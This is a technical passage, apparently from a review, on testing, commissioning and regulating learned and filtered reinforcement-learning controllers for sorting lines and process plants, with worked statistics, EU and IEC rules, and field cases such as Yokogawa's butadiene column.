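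Drift therefore adds to the margin, and it adds more the longer the plant waits to remeasure the curve. If measurement leaves an error of half a point and purity may drift by 0.1 points a day, a fixed cap must be 0.24 to hold for a week and 0.125 to hold for 30 days. The plant can recover part of the difference by starting at 0.275 after each measurement and lowering the cap daily, which gives an average of about 0.20 over 30 days.

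Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tightens the filter when conditions are likely to change faster than the controller can adapt. One network infers the current operating conditions from recent data, and another forecasts them a short time ahead. The method then divides the size of the forecast change by the size of change from which the controller recovered in earlier runs. If this ratio ρ exceeds 1, the highest predicted risk that the filter accepts falls from τ₀ to

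τ = τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1)

where λ sets how strongly the filter reacts. The filter replaces any action above τ with the lowest-risk action that remains acceptable, or with a conservative fallback if there is none. A second component lowers the training reward for risky actions during such periods.

The test was a simulated motorway merge in which traffic density, speed and aggressiveness kept changing. The table gives the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten training seeds.

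| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000-step period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward adjustment only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The filter on its own more than halved violations in the later and worst periods, but violations continued in every version. The experiment also provides little evidence about slow drift, because conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step and each 1,000-step window therefore contained hundreds of changes. That probably explains why the unprotected controller did equally badly in the early and late windows. The study does not report how well the controllers performed their driving task, so the effect of the extra caution on driving performance is unknown.

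Tomashevskiy proves that replacing an action reduces predicted risk if the risk estimate ranks actions correctly to within a bounded error. This condition is hard to meet when the filter is most needed. On a sorting line, a dirty lens could make both the sorter less accurate and the data used to estimate risk less reliable. The filter might then rank a heavy load as safe because the sensor does not detect the contamination. The dirty lens would not affect an independent measurement, such as a hand-sorted sample.

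Other methods also widen or narrow the filter as evidence arrives. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, measure where an approximate model disagrees with reality and make the filter more conservative there. They used this method to train a small wheeled robot with little human intervention. Eisele, Frauenknecht and Solowjow (2026), in *Dyna-style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a filter that avoids states where the learned model is uncertain, so the controller gains freedom as the model improves. For a sorter, this would mean starting with a low cap and raising it as measurements at heavier loads came in. But someone would have to run the heavier loads to get those measurements, perhaps in a trial whose product goes back through the line.

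### The case for running MPC alone

A predictive filter already contains a process model, a set of limits and an optimiser that plans several steps ahead. Replacing its objective, (a₀ − a_L)², with throughput turns it into model predictive control (MPC), so an engineer who can build the filter needs a reason to keep the learned controller.

One answer is that a filter can work with a cruder model. To enforce the density cap of 0.20, it needs only a lower bound of 92% on purity at that density. To find the most profitable load, MPC also needs yield, prices and some forecast of the feed. A learned controller can learn these from plant records or from a detailed simulator that is too slow for online optimisation. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) study the use of plant records for a polymerisation reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*.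 They train the controller on historical data and correct its actions when it is deployed.

Model error also affects MPC. An MPC that treats the purity curve as exact will run the sorter at 0.30 and miss the purity limit whenever true purity is lower than the curve predicts. *Control of a Dynamic Bioreactor with Automated Back-Off Calculating Nonlinear MPC* (Dobler and Jäschke, 2026) compares ordinary MPC with a robust version that calculates safety margins automatically, intended to make the process safer. Under the same uncertainty about purity, MPC and a filtered learned controller both have to reduce the load by a third.

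The argument from speed is weaker than it first appears. A neural network produces an action very quickly, but Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that their filter has to solve an optimisation problem online. Adding it to a fast network gives up much of the time saved. Learning saves computation only if the check is cheap too:

- *Approximate non-linear model predictive control* (2023) trains a network to copy MPC's whole planned sequence, then checks the sequence with one forward simulation. If the sequence breaks a limit or costs more than a known safe candidate, the system uses the candidate. In two simulated benchmarks this was orders of magnitude faster than online optimisation, and it stayed safe where an unchecked network failed.
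- Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter itself, without a process model, in a form that still allows a formal safety certificate. In simulation it needed less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter and intervened less.

Neither advantage matters much for a feed rate that changes once per batch. A computer has seconds or minutes to find one number, which is plenty of time for MPC on a small model. Speed matters more when the controller must choose among many combinations of actions. With 11 possible pressing actions per step, ten steps allow about 26 billion sequences. Optimisation software does not have to try them all, but MPC becomes slow with on/off choices of this kind.

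Plain MPC performed better in the most direct comparison. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) simulated a penicillin reactor in which the concentration of microorganisms must stay below a limit. They trained a neural network to copy MPC, deliberately leaving it room for improvement, and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. They tested each controller from 100 starting conditions.

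| Controller | Mean return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 116.2 | 0 |
| Neural copy of MPC | 96.4 | 3 |
| Best fine-tuned controller | 110.1 | 0 |

Fine-tuning recovered about 70% of what the copy had lost, but the learned controller, the best of many training runs, still earned 5% less than MPC. MPC's model probably used the same equations as the simulated reactor, which would favour MPC in this comparison. Its model would be less accurate on a real plant, and a learned controller trained on the real process might then catch up. None of these learned controllers had a filter, so their zero violations in testing don't guarantee that they would stay within limits in operation.

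Nekoei, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2026) report a better result for filtered learning in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*. Their controller for isolated power grids used 24% less fuel without increasing battery wear, and satisfied every constraint. It outperformed the industry's current rules and standard constrained reinforcement learning. This supports replacing simple rules with filtered learning, but doesn't show whether filtered learning is a better replacement than MPC.

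The two approaches can also be combined. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) keeps robust MPC as the controller and uses reinforcement learning to tune its parameters, making it less conservative while preserving safety. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (Braniff and Tian, 2025) starts with a network that reproduces linear MPC exactly, then lets it learn the process's nonlinear behaviour. On a simulated safety-critical reactor, the resulting controller clearly outperformed a standard learning algorithm trained from scratch. Evaluating the precomputed control law as a network was also seven times faster than the usual method when the law had nine regions, but took only a little over 30% less time when it had more than 2,000.

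For a line where the controller sets only the feed rate, these results suggest trying MPC before training a controller. The feed-rate benchmark of Maus and colleagues had no MPC baseline, so it is unknown whether their learned controller would have beaten MPC. Learning is more promising where the limits are simple enough for a filter to enforce but the most profitable sequence of decisions is hard to compute, such as when several containers share a press and the next truckload is unknown.

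## Tests, commissioning and rules before a controller goes live

A plant's owner has to decide when a controller is ready to run the line, whether it is MPC, a learned controller or a learned controller with a filter. The evidence usually starts with test runs in a simulator, and in the best case none of these runs breaks the purity limit.

### What a clean test record proves

A clean record proves less than it appears to. If a controller breaks the limit in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that fails in one run out of 20 therefore has a 36% chance of completing 20 test runs without a violation. The 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

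p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

From about 30 runs upwards, the bound is close to 3/n.

A plant that ships 500 loads a year and can accept one rejection needs a failure rate of no more than 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 runs without a failure to show. That many runs is practical in simulation. Maus and colleagues trained their feed-rate controller on 1,000 runs, so a test of that size would take only about 500 more runs than the training did.

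One violation in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 1% to 1.6%. The plant would then need to reach 473 runs in total, with no further violations, to bring the bound back to 1%.

The bound holds only if the engineers did not use the same runs to choose the controller. If they train ten controllers that each fail in 5% of runs and test each one 20 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one has no failures. The engineers would then install that controller, although it is no better than the others. The final test therefore needs new runs.

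Runs on a real line are rarely independent, because bales made on the same day share a dirty lens and often come from the same truckloads. Suppose a plant makes 20 bales a day for 15 days without a failure. If the correlation between bales from the same day is 0.3, a standard correction divides the 300 bales by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. They then count as about 45 independent bales, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 6.4%.

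### Searching for the conditions that cause failures

Random test runs mostly repeat ordinary conditions. If blocked air valves affect one run in 200, a test of 300 runs will include that fault only once or twice on average. Stress testing deliberately simulates rare conditions like this. For a sorting line, these could include dead valves and stray paper, based on the Leoben trials, and an engineer could add feed surges, a dirty lens and a late purity reading.

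A stress test shows where a controller fails but not how often it will fail in service, because the engineer picked the hard conditions. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine a stress test with a separate estimate of risk. Their procedure takes a finished controller and ends in one of three decisions:

1. The plant writes a "deployment contract". This states which conditions the controller must handle and how common each is, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% in the tests), the error rate α allowed for the approval procedure (10%) and a fallback controller. The contract in the tests mixed 70% normal and 30% stressed conditions.
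2. A search program simulates the controller under about 150 combinations of stress, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. It looks for the boundary between conditions the controller can handle and conditions in which it fails.
3. A small neural network, trained on 200 other controllers, converts the search results into a predicted risk p̂.
4. Another 500 controllers show how far the network tends to underestimate risk. Each runs under fresh conditions drawn from the contract and counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of them. From the errors on these controllers, the procedure calculates a safety margin q.
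5. The procedure approves the new controller if p̂ + q is at most 5% and rejects it if p̂ alone is above 5%. Otherwise it abstains, and the fallback controller runs the plant.

The search in step 2 uses a statistical model that predicts the controller's score under conditions nobody has tried yet. After each run, it picks the condition x with the highest value of

a(x) = −|μ(x) − h| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x)

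Here μ is the predicted score, h is the pass mark, σ is the model's uncertainty and w is how common the condition is under the contract. The first term favours conditions where the controller only just passes or fails. The other two favour conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain and conditions that the plant will often meet. The weight γ grows during the search, so early runs explore widely and later ones concentrate on common conditions.

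The search targets borderline cases, so its failure rate is very different from what the rate would be in service. The calibration in step 4 therefore needs fresh conditions.

The score itself combines three measures:

score = 1 − (0.5 · violation rate + 0.3 · tail risk + 0.2 · recovery time)

Recovery time is measured as a share of the run's length, and a run fails if it scores below 0.8. This is more lenient than a buyer would be, because a controller could break its limits in 40% of the steps and still pass if the other two terms were zero. Those terms would normally rise too, but a sorting plant would do better to fail any run that produces an off-specification bale.

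### Results on two simulated plants

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on a digital twin of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 21 built-in disturbances. The paper mill more closely resembles a sorting line because its limits concern product quality. The paper's weight per square metre must stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%.

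The table gives averages over the two plants. Wrong approvals are the share of approved controllers that fail, and coverage is the share that receive a definite decision. The last column gives results with each method adjusted to 85% coverage, for a fairer comparison.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Coverage | Wrong approvals at 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% |
| Boundary search without contract weighting | – | – | 7.2% |
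| Several networks that vote | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 12.8% | 89.4% | 11.8% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 97.2% | – |

In the paper's main comparison, DEPLOY-RL roughly halves wrong approvals, from 8.6% for the best baseline to 4.4%. That comparison leaves out the strongest competing method, an older boundary search that ignores how common each condition is. At equal coverage, DEPLOY-RL reduces wrong approvals by a third relative to that search, from 7.2% to 4.8%. It also needed fewer simulated runs per controller, 152 against 185.

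The rate of wrong approvals was 3.7% at the paper mill and 5.1% on the Tennessee Eastman process, where the disturbances are more varied.

The option to abstain contributed most to the result. Without it, wrong approvals rose to 16.4%, compared with 12.0% without the targeted search and 8.2% without the contract weighting. But abstaining is only as safe as the fallback controller, which here was a robust MPC. Robust MPC had a failure rate of 11.2% as a baseline, so a plant should put its fallback controller through the same stress test.

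### What the guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove that the chance of a controller being both unsafe and approved is at most α, or 10% in their tests. A plant owner wants to know how likely an approved controller is to be unsafe, which also depends on the share of controllers that pass.

| Share of controllers approved | Largest share of approved controllers that could be unsafe |
|---|---|
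| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

If only a fifth of controllers pass, half of those could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold. To limit the unsafe share of passing controllers to 5%, the plant would have to set α to 1%. The reported coverage of 88.6% does not measure this share, because it counts rejections as well as approvals, so a procedure that rejected every controller would have 100% coverage.

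The proof also requires new controllers to resemble the ones used for calibration, which came from 18 combinations of training settings, each repeated with about 28 random seeds. Submitting the best of 15 training runs, or training with a new reward, violates this condition. When Jang and colleagues carried the procedure over from one plant to the other, wrong approvals rose to 12–15%.

The stress conditions also have to be right. With a 10% mismatch between the contract and the conditions the controllers met, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% mismatch they reached 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. A sorting plant could easily have a mismatch that large after a new collection contract changed its feed. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the simulator. They recommend checking the digital twin and running the controller alongside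 the existing one before handing over control.

Anyone reusing the method should check the margin q first. With the formulas as printed in the paper, the procedure can approve a controller only if q is at most 0.05. This requires at least 451 of the 500 calibration controllers to be either safe or rated by the network as at least 95% likely to be unsafe. If the pool contains many unsafe controllers that the network rates below 95%, the procedure cannot approve any controller.

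A plant with only one controller to approve can instead count failures in simulated runs, with conditions drawn at random from the contract, as Petsagkourakis and colleagues did for batch processes. With 152 runs, the number DEPLOY-RL uses for its search, two failures or fewer show with 95% confidence that this controller's failure rate is below 5%. The test needs no other controllers for calibration, but it rejects many good controllers. One with a true failure rate of 3% would pass only about one time in six. With 500 runs, the plant could allow 16 failures, and the same controller would pass about two times in three. DEPLOY-RL makes more sense where each simulated run is slow or where a company approves many similar controllers. Its search is useful with either method, because engineers who learn that a controller fails once the purity reading is four minutes late know what to fix.

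### From recorded data to live control

A controller that passes in simulation must still be tested with the plant's own sensors, network and staff. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, recommends doing this in stages. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick repeats, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. They should continue testing in production only after enough of this earlier testing. The guidance addresses critical infrastructure such as waterworks, but the sequence isn't specific to it.

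Replaying recorded plant data is an easy first test. Engineers feed the controller a few months of sensor readings and compare the feed rates it proposes with those the operators chose. This exposes simple faults, such as a reading in the wrong unit or an extreme response to a missing value. It cannot show what purity the controller would have achieved, because the recorded purity resulted from the operators' choices.

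Engineers can use a digital twin to answer that question if it responds to changes as the plant does. For the paper mill, Jang and colleagues compared the twin with production records it had not seen. They checked the spread of each measurement, how each one varied over time and how the process reacted to a sudden change in a setting. The last check is especially important for control because a twin can reproduce average purity exactly and still get the effect of a higher feed wrong. At the Austrian packaging plant, one step up in the bag opener's speed lowered the load on the first sorter, so this check would have exposed a twin that assumed the load rose steadily with speed.

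Engineers can then connect the actual control computer to the simulated plant, a setup called hardware in the loop. This can reveal delays that a pure simulation leaves out. CISA notes that virtual copies of the plant's controllers make such tests faster when physical effects don't need modelling.

The next step is to run the controller on live data without letting it act. In shadow mode, it only records what it would have done. In advisory mode, it shows its proposal to an operator, who accepts or ignores it. CISA suggests putting such recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Advisory results tend to make the controller look better than it is, because operators filter out its worst proposals. The log should therefore include the rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them.

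CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator has time to approve a feed rate that changes once per batch, but not a belt speed that changes every few seconds.

Limited authority is a compromise in which the controller acts by itself, but only within a narrow band around a setting the operators trust. In the illustrative sorter, purity is 0.98 − 0.20x at occupation density x, and the limit is 92%. If the operators normally run it at 0.25 and the controller may choose anything from 0.22 to 0.28, purity stays between 92.4% and 93.6%. Even the controller's worst choice then meets the limit, as long as the curve overstates purity by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The plant can widen the band as clean bales accumulate, but only slowly, because by the sample-size formula the failure rate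 could still be 5% after 59 independent bales without a failure.

Operators need a way to take over at any time, and the plant needs a rule for when the fallback controller takes over automatically. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control when performance or safety falls too low. An obvious threshold for a sorting line is a gap between predicted and measured purity. If the plant checks every ten minutes and switches whenever the reading is at least two standard errors below the prediction, chance alone will trigger about three switches a day. At three standard errors, a false alarm occurs about once every five days, but real faults take longer to detect. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and cause needless downtime.

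Like a safety filter, the fallback has to take over while the container still has enough purity reserve for the material on the belt. Operators who rarely run the line by hand lose the skill, which CISA also lists as a risk, so a plant may want to schedule some shifts without the learned controller.

Test results are no longer valid once the controller or the plant changes. Retraining produces a new policy, even with the same settings, and its quality can vary widely, as it did in the ContainerGym experiments. A retrained controller therefore needs to repeat the whole simulated test and spend at least a short period in advisory mode. After a change to the sorter, such as new nozzles or a software update, the accuracy curve may shift even though the policy is the same. The engineers then have to measure the curve, refit the twin and repeat the tests, in that order. No single event signals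 a slow change, so CISA recommends logging the system's inputs and outputs and watching for drift.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is protection that depends on a system working correctly, such as a sensor and valve that shut off a reactor before it overheats. In process plants, a safety instrumented system provides this protection. It normally has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, separate from the controls that run production. The international standard IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2016) sets requirements for designing, installing and maintaining these systems so that they can bring the process to a safe state or keep it there. The IEC 61511 set now on sale (IEC, 2026) still contains the 2016 edition of this part, with a 2017 amendment.

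A learned controller for a distillation column would be part of the production control system, which is separate from the safety system. If it drives the pressure too high, the safety system shuts the column down whatever the controller does. The controller can still affect safety indirectly, because running the column close to the shutdown point triggers the safety system more often. The engineers who designed the safety system assumed a certain number of triggers per year, and they would need to check that assumption before the controller goes live.

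The parent standard, IEC 61508, covers all industries, and its rules on AI are changing. The IEC (2026) closed voting on 13 November 2026 on a third edition of Part 1, whose scope now clarifies how the standard relates to AI. According to the draft page from BSI, the British standards body (*BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*), the new edition sorts AI software into classes. Class I, broadly the software that existing safety methods can handle, falls directly under the standard. Class II is covered only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

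ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report that offers guidance on AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 of the unfinished TS 22440 as setting requirements for the same three uses on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of TS 22440, also titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives application examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed in April 2026.

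On a sorting line, conventional safeguards such as emergency stops and interlocked guards protect staff from the AI-controlled machine. The learned controller cannot override these safeguards, so it needs no safety rating of its own.

None of these standards requires a plant to protect purity. According to the draft of IEC 61508, however, failures can have serious economic consequences, and companies could use the standard for systems that protect equipment or product. A plant could therefore voluntarily design its purity filter to IEC 61508. Few owners are likely to want that for plastic bales, since the documentation would probably cost more than the rejected loads.

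### European law

Two EU laws could apply to a learned controller on a sorting line, one on machinery and one on AI. Both are in transition.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act take effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules of the AI Act apply to listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products; matching requirements for machinery are due by the same date |

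The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machines that work together as a whole, including sorting lines. It applies from January 2027, a date that did not change when the EU delayed parts of the AI Act, as the testing company Intertek points out in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and it defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health, so software that keeps PET at 98% purity does not perform a safety function.

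The regulation still affects a purity controller, because the controller moves machinery. The regulation's requirements for control systems apply wherever a hazard exists, whatever the software is for. Errors in the control logic must not create a hazardous situation, and machines must not start unexpectedly. For example, a controller that decides when to empty a container must not be able to start the press while someone is clearing a jam. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space and remain correctable at all times. These additional rules clearly cover a controller that keeps learning in the plant, but it is less clear whether they cover one that stops learning before installation.

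Adding a learned controller to an existing line can also count as a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for certain kinds of new protective measures. Software that runs the belt faster than the manufacturer allowed might meet this test, but software that only picks feed rates within the range the line was built for should not.

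The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, AI used solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control, in aspects unrelated to safety, is not a safety component. This rule addresses cases like purity control almost directly, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its purpose.

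The amendment also stops the act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery, and the EU will instead write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. In principle, a manufacturer then needs only one conformity assessment for a machine with an AI safety component, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP. The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers. That dispute is about safety components, so it has little bearing on a controller that only trades throughput against purity.

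A controller that affects only product purity therefore falls outside the high-risk rules and the functional-safety standards. The AI Act still requires companies that provide or use any AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Otherwise, the sales contract and the plant's own quality management govern purity. No authority has to approve the controller, so the plant decides how many clean runs are enough.

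The exemption depends on the word "solely", so it doesn't cover some sorting tasks. If a sorter removes lithium batteries that could catch fire in the press, a missed battery endangers people as well as lowering purity. The same could apply if staff rely on the learned controller to prevent overflows that they would have to clear by hand. An owner can avoid most of these cases by giving such tasks to separate conventional equipment and limiting the learned controller to settings that are all safe for people.

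## Learned controllers on physical machines and in operating plants

Learned controllers have run several physical sorting machines and at least two process plants. Researchers counted how often the sorting machines failed, mostly in short tests. The plant reports cover up to four years of operation, but most come from the company that sells the controller, and they contain few counts of any kind.

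### Separating parcels on a conveyor

Parcels often reach a sorting machine in bunches, and the machine has to separate them before later equipment can handle them one at a time. In the 2025 conference paper *Optimizing Parcels Sorting Through Reinforcement Learning for Intralogistics*, Roveda, Maccarini and colleagues trained a PPO controller to do this. The controller runs a module made by SAIET Engineering, a grid of 25 small conveying units. Each unit has an adjustable speed and direction, so the controller sets 50 values at once. A camera system locates the parcels 16 times a second.

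The controller trained for 16 hours in a simulator that calculates how parcels move and bump into each other sideways but ignores friction and inertia. Its reward depends on the smallest gap between successive parcels leaving the module, with a large bonus when at least three parcels are present and none overlap. Wide gaps therefore cannot make up for an overlap, which avoids the weakness of Maus and colleagues' averaged purity reward.

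In simulation, the controller separated about 97% of 1,000 parcels correctly. On the real machine, with two modules in a row, the figure was 96.5%. It fell to 94% when the team mixed in envelopes, which the controller had never handled in training. The team had retrained the camera software to recognise envelopes, so only the controller was untrained on them.

The gap between simulation and hardware is only half a percentage point, which is encouraging for such a simple simulator. Roveda and colleagues do not report how many parcels they tested on hardware, but if it was also 1,000, chance alone could easily produce a gap that size.

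Accuracy here measures whether parcels are separated by a gap. This differs from purity because an overlapping pair becomes a sorting mistake only if the next machine mishandles it. At 6,000 parcels per hour, a 3.5% error rate still means about 210 failures to leave a gap every hour.

All the tests ran at about 6,000 parcels per hour, so they do not show how accuracy changes with speed. In the simulation, however, errors occurred mainly during short spikes in load. Roveda and colleagues also attribute much of the lower accuracy with envelopes to occasional bursts of mixed items. Surges in the laboratory sorters similarly caused more harm than would be expected from the average load. The team did not test a rule-based controller on the same machine, so the benefit of learning over fixed rules is unknown.

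### Throwing scrap metal into bins

A delta robot, a fast picking arm that hangs above a conveyor, normally carries each piece of scrap to its bin before letting go. Throwing the piece saves time but risks a miss. Louette, Lambrechts and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Improve Delta Robot Throws for Sorting Scrap Metal*, trained a controller to choose where to release each piece, how fast to move and where to stop. It makes one decision per throw and earns

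r = b − t, if the piece lands in the bin

r = −t, if it misses

where t is the time the throw takes and b is the time the robot would need to carry the same piece to the same bin. Carrying therefore earns zero on average, and throwing is worthwhile only if its average reward is positive.

During training, the simulator randomly varied the bin positions, the gripper's delay, and the size and mass of the pieces, so that the controller would not depend on exact values. The researchers then tried the controller on a real robot without further training. The robot made 75 throws, covering five pieces, five bins and three regions of the conveyor.

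| Test | Pieces in the right bin | Mean time | Correct pieces per second of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, carrying | 100% (assumed) | 180 ms | 5.6 |
| Simulation, throwing | 89% | 107 ms | 8.3 |
| Real robot, carrying | 100% | 380 ms | 2.6 |
| Real robot, throwing | 83% | 332 ms | 2.5 |

In simulation, throwing put about 50% more pieces in the right bin per second of movement than carrying did. On the real robot, it put about 5% fewer per second, because the 13% saving in time did not make up for the misses. The reward formula also ranks throwing below carrying. With b at 380 ms, the average reward for a throw is about 0.827 × 380 − 332 = −18 ms.

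Throwing would break even at a success rate of 87%. The test was too small to rule out that rate, since 62 successes in 75 throws are compatible with a true rate of about 73% to 90%. Louette and colleagues conclude that the policy transfers well to reality. Its success rate dropped by only six percentage points, but it lost most of its speed advantage.

In the simulations, the same algorithm with different training settings took 90 ms per throw but hit the bin only 65% of the time. Slower throws were not always more accurate. The slowest learned policy took 146 ms and succeeded 75% of the time, so the quality of training also made a difference.

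The reward is the same for every miss, although a piece that lands in a neighbouring bin contaminates another product, while one that lands on the floor is only lost. Louette and colleagues do not report where the 13 missed pieces landed. The operator of a plant with a purity limit would need to know this, and would probably want a larger penalty for landing in the wrong bin.

### Sorting waste in office buildings

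In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for mobile robots that move office workers' wrongly sorted waste into the correct recycling, compost or landfill bin. They trained it both in simulation and on real robots. Twenty robots practised at 20 waste stations, making 540,000 attempts over four months, and the team regularly retrained the controller on the new data.

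Real-world practice helped the full system move 84% of the misplaced objects to the right bin in nine difficult test scenes, compared with 67% for a controller trained only in simulation. Without the separate vision model that marked misplaced objects, the success rate was 59%, so that model mattered even more than the practice.

Learning on real machines was acceptable here because a mistake usually meant a yoghurt pot in the wrong bin. Fixed limits prevented more serious accidents. The arm could move only within a box around the waste trays, it stopped before a predicted collision, and all movement stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons. These limits worked like a simple safety filter for people and equipment, but they did not control purity.

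The team also measured how much misplaced waste the robots removed, by weight, during three periods of everyday use.

| Period | Visits to waste stations | Reduction in misplaced waste |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 15 | 53% |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 51 | 52% |
| May to August 2022 | 277 | 39% |

The first two periods had few visits because the pandemic kept people at home. When the offices filled up again, the robots encountered overflowing bins, tightly packed waste and objects too large to grip. Both the amount and the variety of waste increased, so the drop to 39% does not measure the effect of load alone. The controller chose one movement per second throughout, so the robots did not work faster.

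A 39% reduction in impurities would raise a bin from 90% purity to about 94%. That would meet the German limit for flexible packaging but not the one for PET bottles.

### Two valves on a butadiene column

The best-documented case in a process plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and is now part of ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points.

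Waste heat and steam supply the column's energy. Using more waste heat saves steam, but the liquid in the column must stay near a set level because fluctuations can spoil the product. Rain and snow disturb this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to compensate, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

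The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) in 2018. They designed it to learn from relatively few trials even when a plant has many sensors and valves. Yokogawa tested it on a small training rig with three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated chemical plant in 2020 before starting the Yokkaichi project in August 2020.

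The path to live operation took 18 months for two valves:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and FKDPP learned to control it there.
2. They checked the controller against past operating data, including how it responded when problems had occurred, and then against live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its proposals and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
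4. The controller then operated the valves directly, within limits set by fixed rules. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

The long advisory stage gave operators time to get used to a controller that moved the valves in unfamiliar ways, but they were still nervous when it took over. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times to ask if they could stop the controller.

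### How the column kept its product in specification

The first continuous trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products met strict standards and that JSR shipped them. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, later said that operators never had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product.

The controller protected quality mainly by keeping the liquid close to its target level. Plant staff said it kept the level within 5% of the target, and that they hoped to narrow this to 2%. Level is easy to measure continuously, so the controller could correct a disturbance before it affected the product. Yokogawa's reports do not include the reward formula, the purity limit or any purity measurements, so it is unclear whether the reward penalized low purity or only straying from the target level.

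Thirty-five clean days are also weak evidence of reliability. If each day counts as an independent test, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with off-specification product is 8%. The days all fell in one winter, so they were not independent and the true bound is higher. The strength of this evidence also depends on how often operators made off-specification product before. If they did so once every two months on average, they would have had a better than even chance of 35 clean days themselves.

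Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year. The outside temperature varied by about 40°C during the test, and the companies observed no problems. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without any problems related to the model.

Four years without an off-specification day would put the upper bound on the rate of such days at about 0.2%. But Sakura's statement covers only problems that someone traced to the model, so it might not count a batch that failed after an unusual change in the feed, even if a better controller could have prevented the failure.

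The accounts also differ on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, that shutdown provides little evidence that the original model could handle a modified plant.

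### The 40% steam saving

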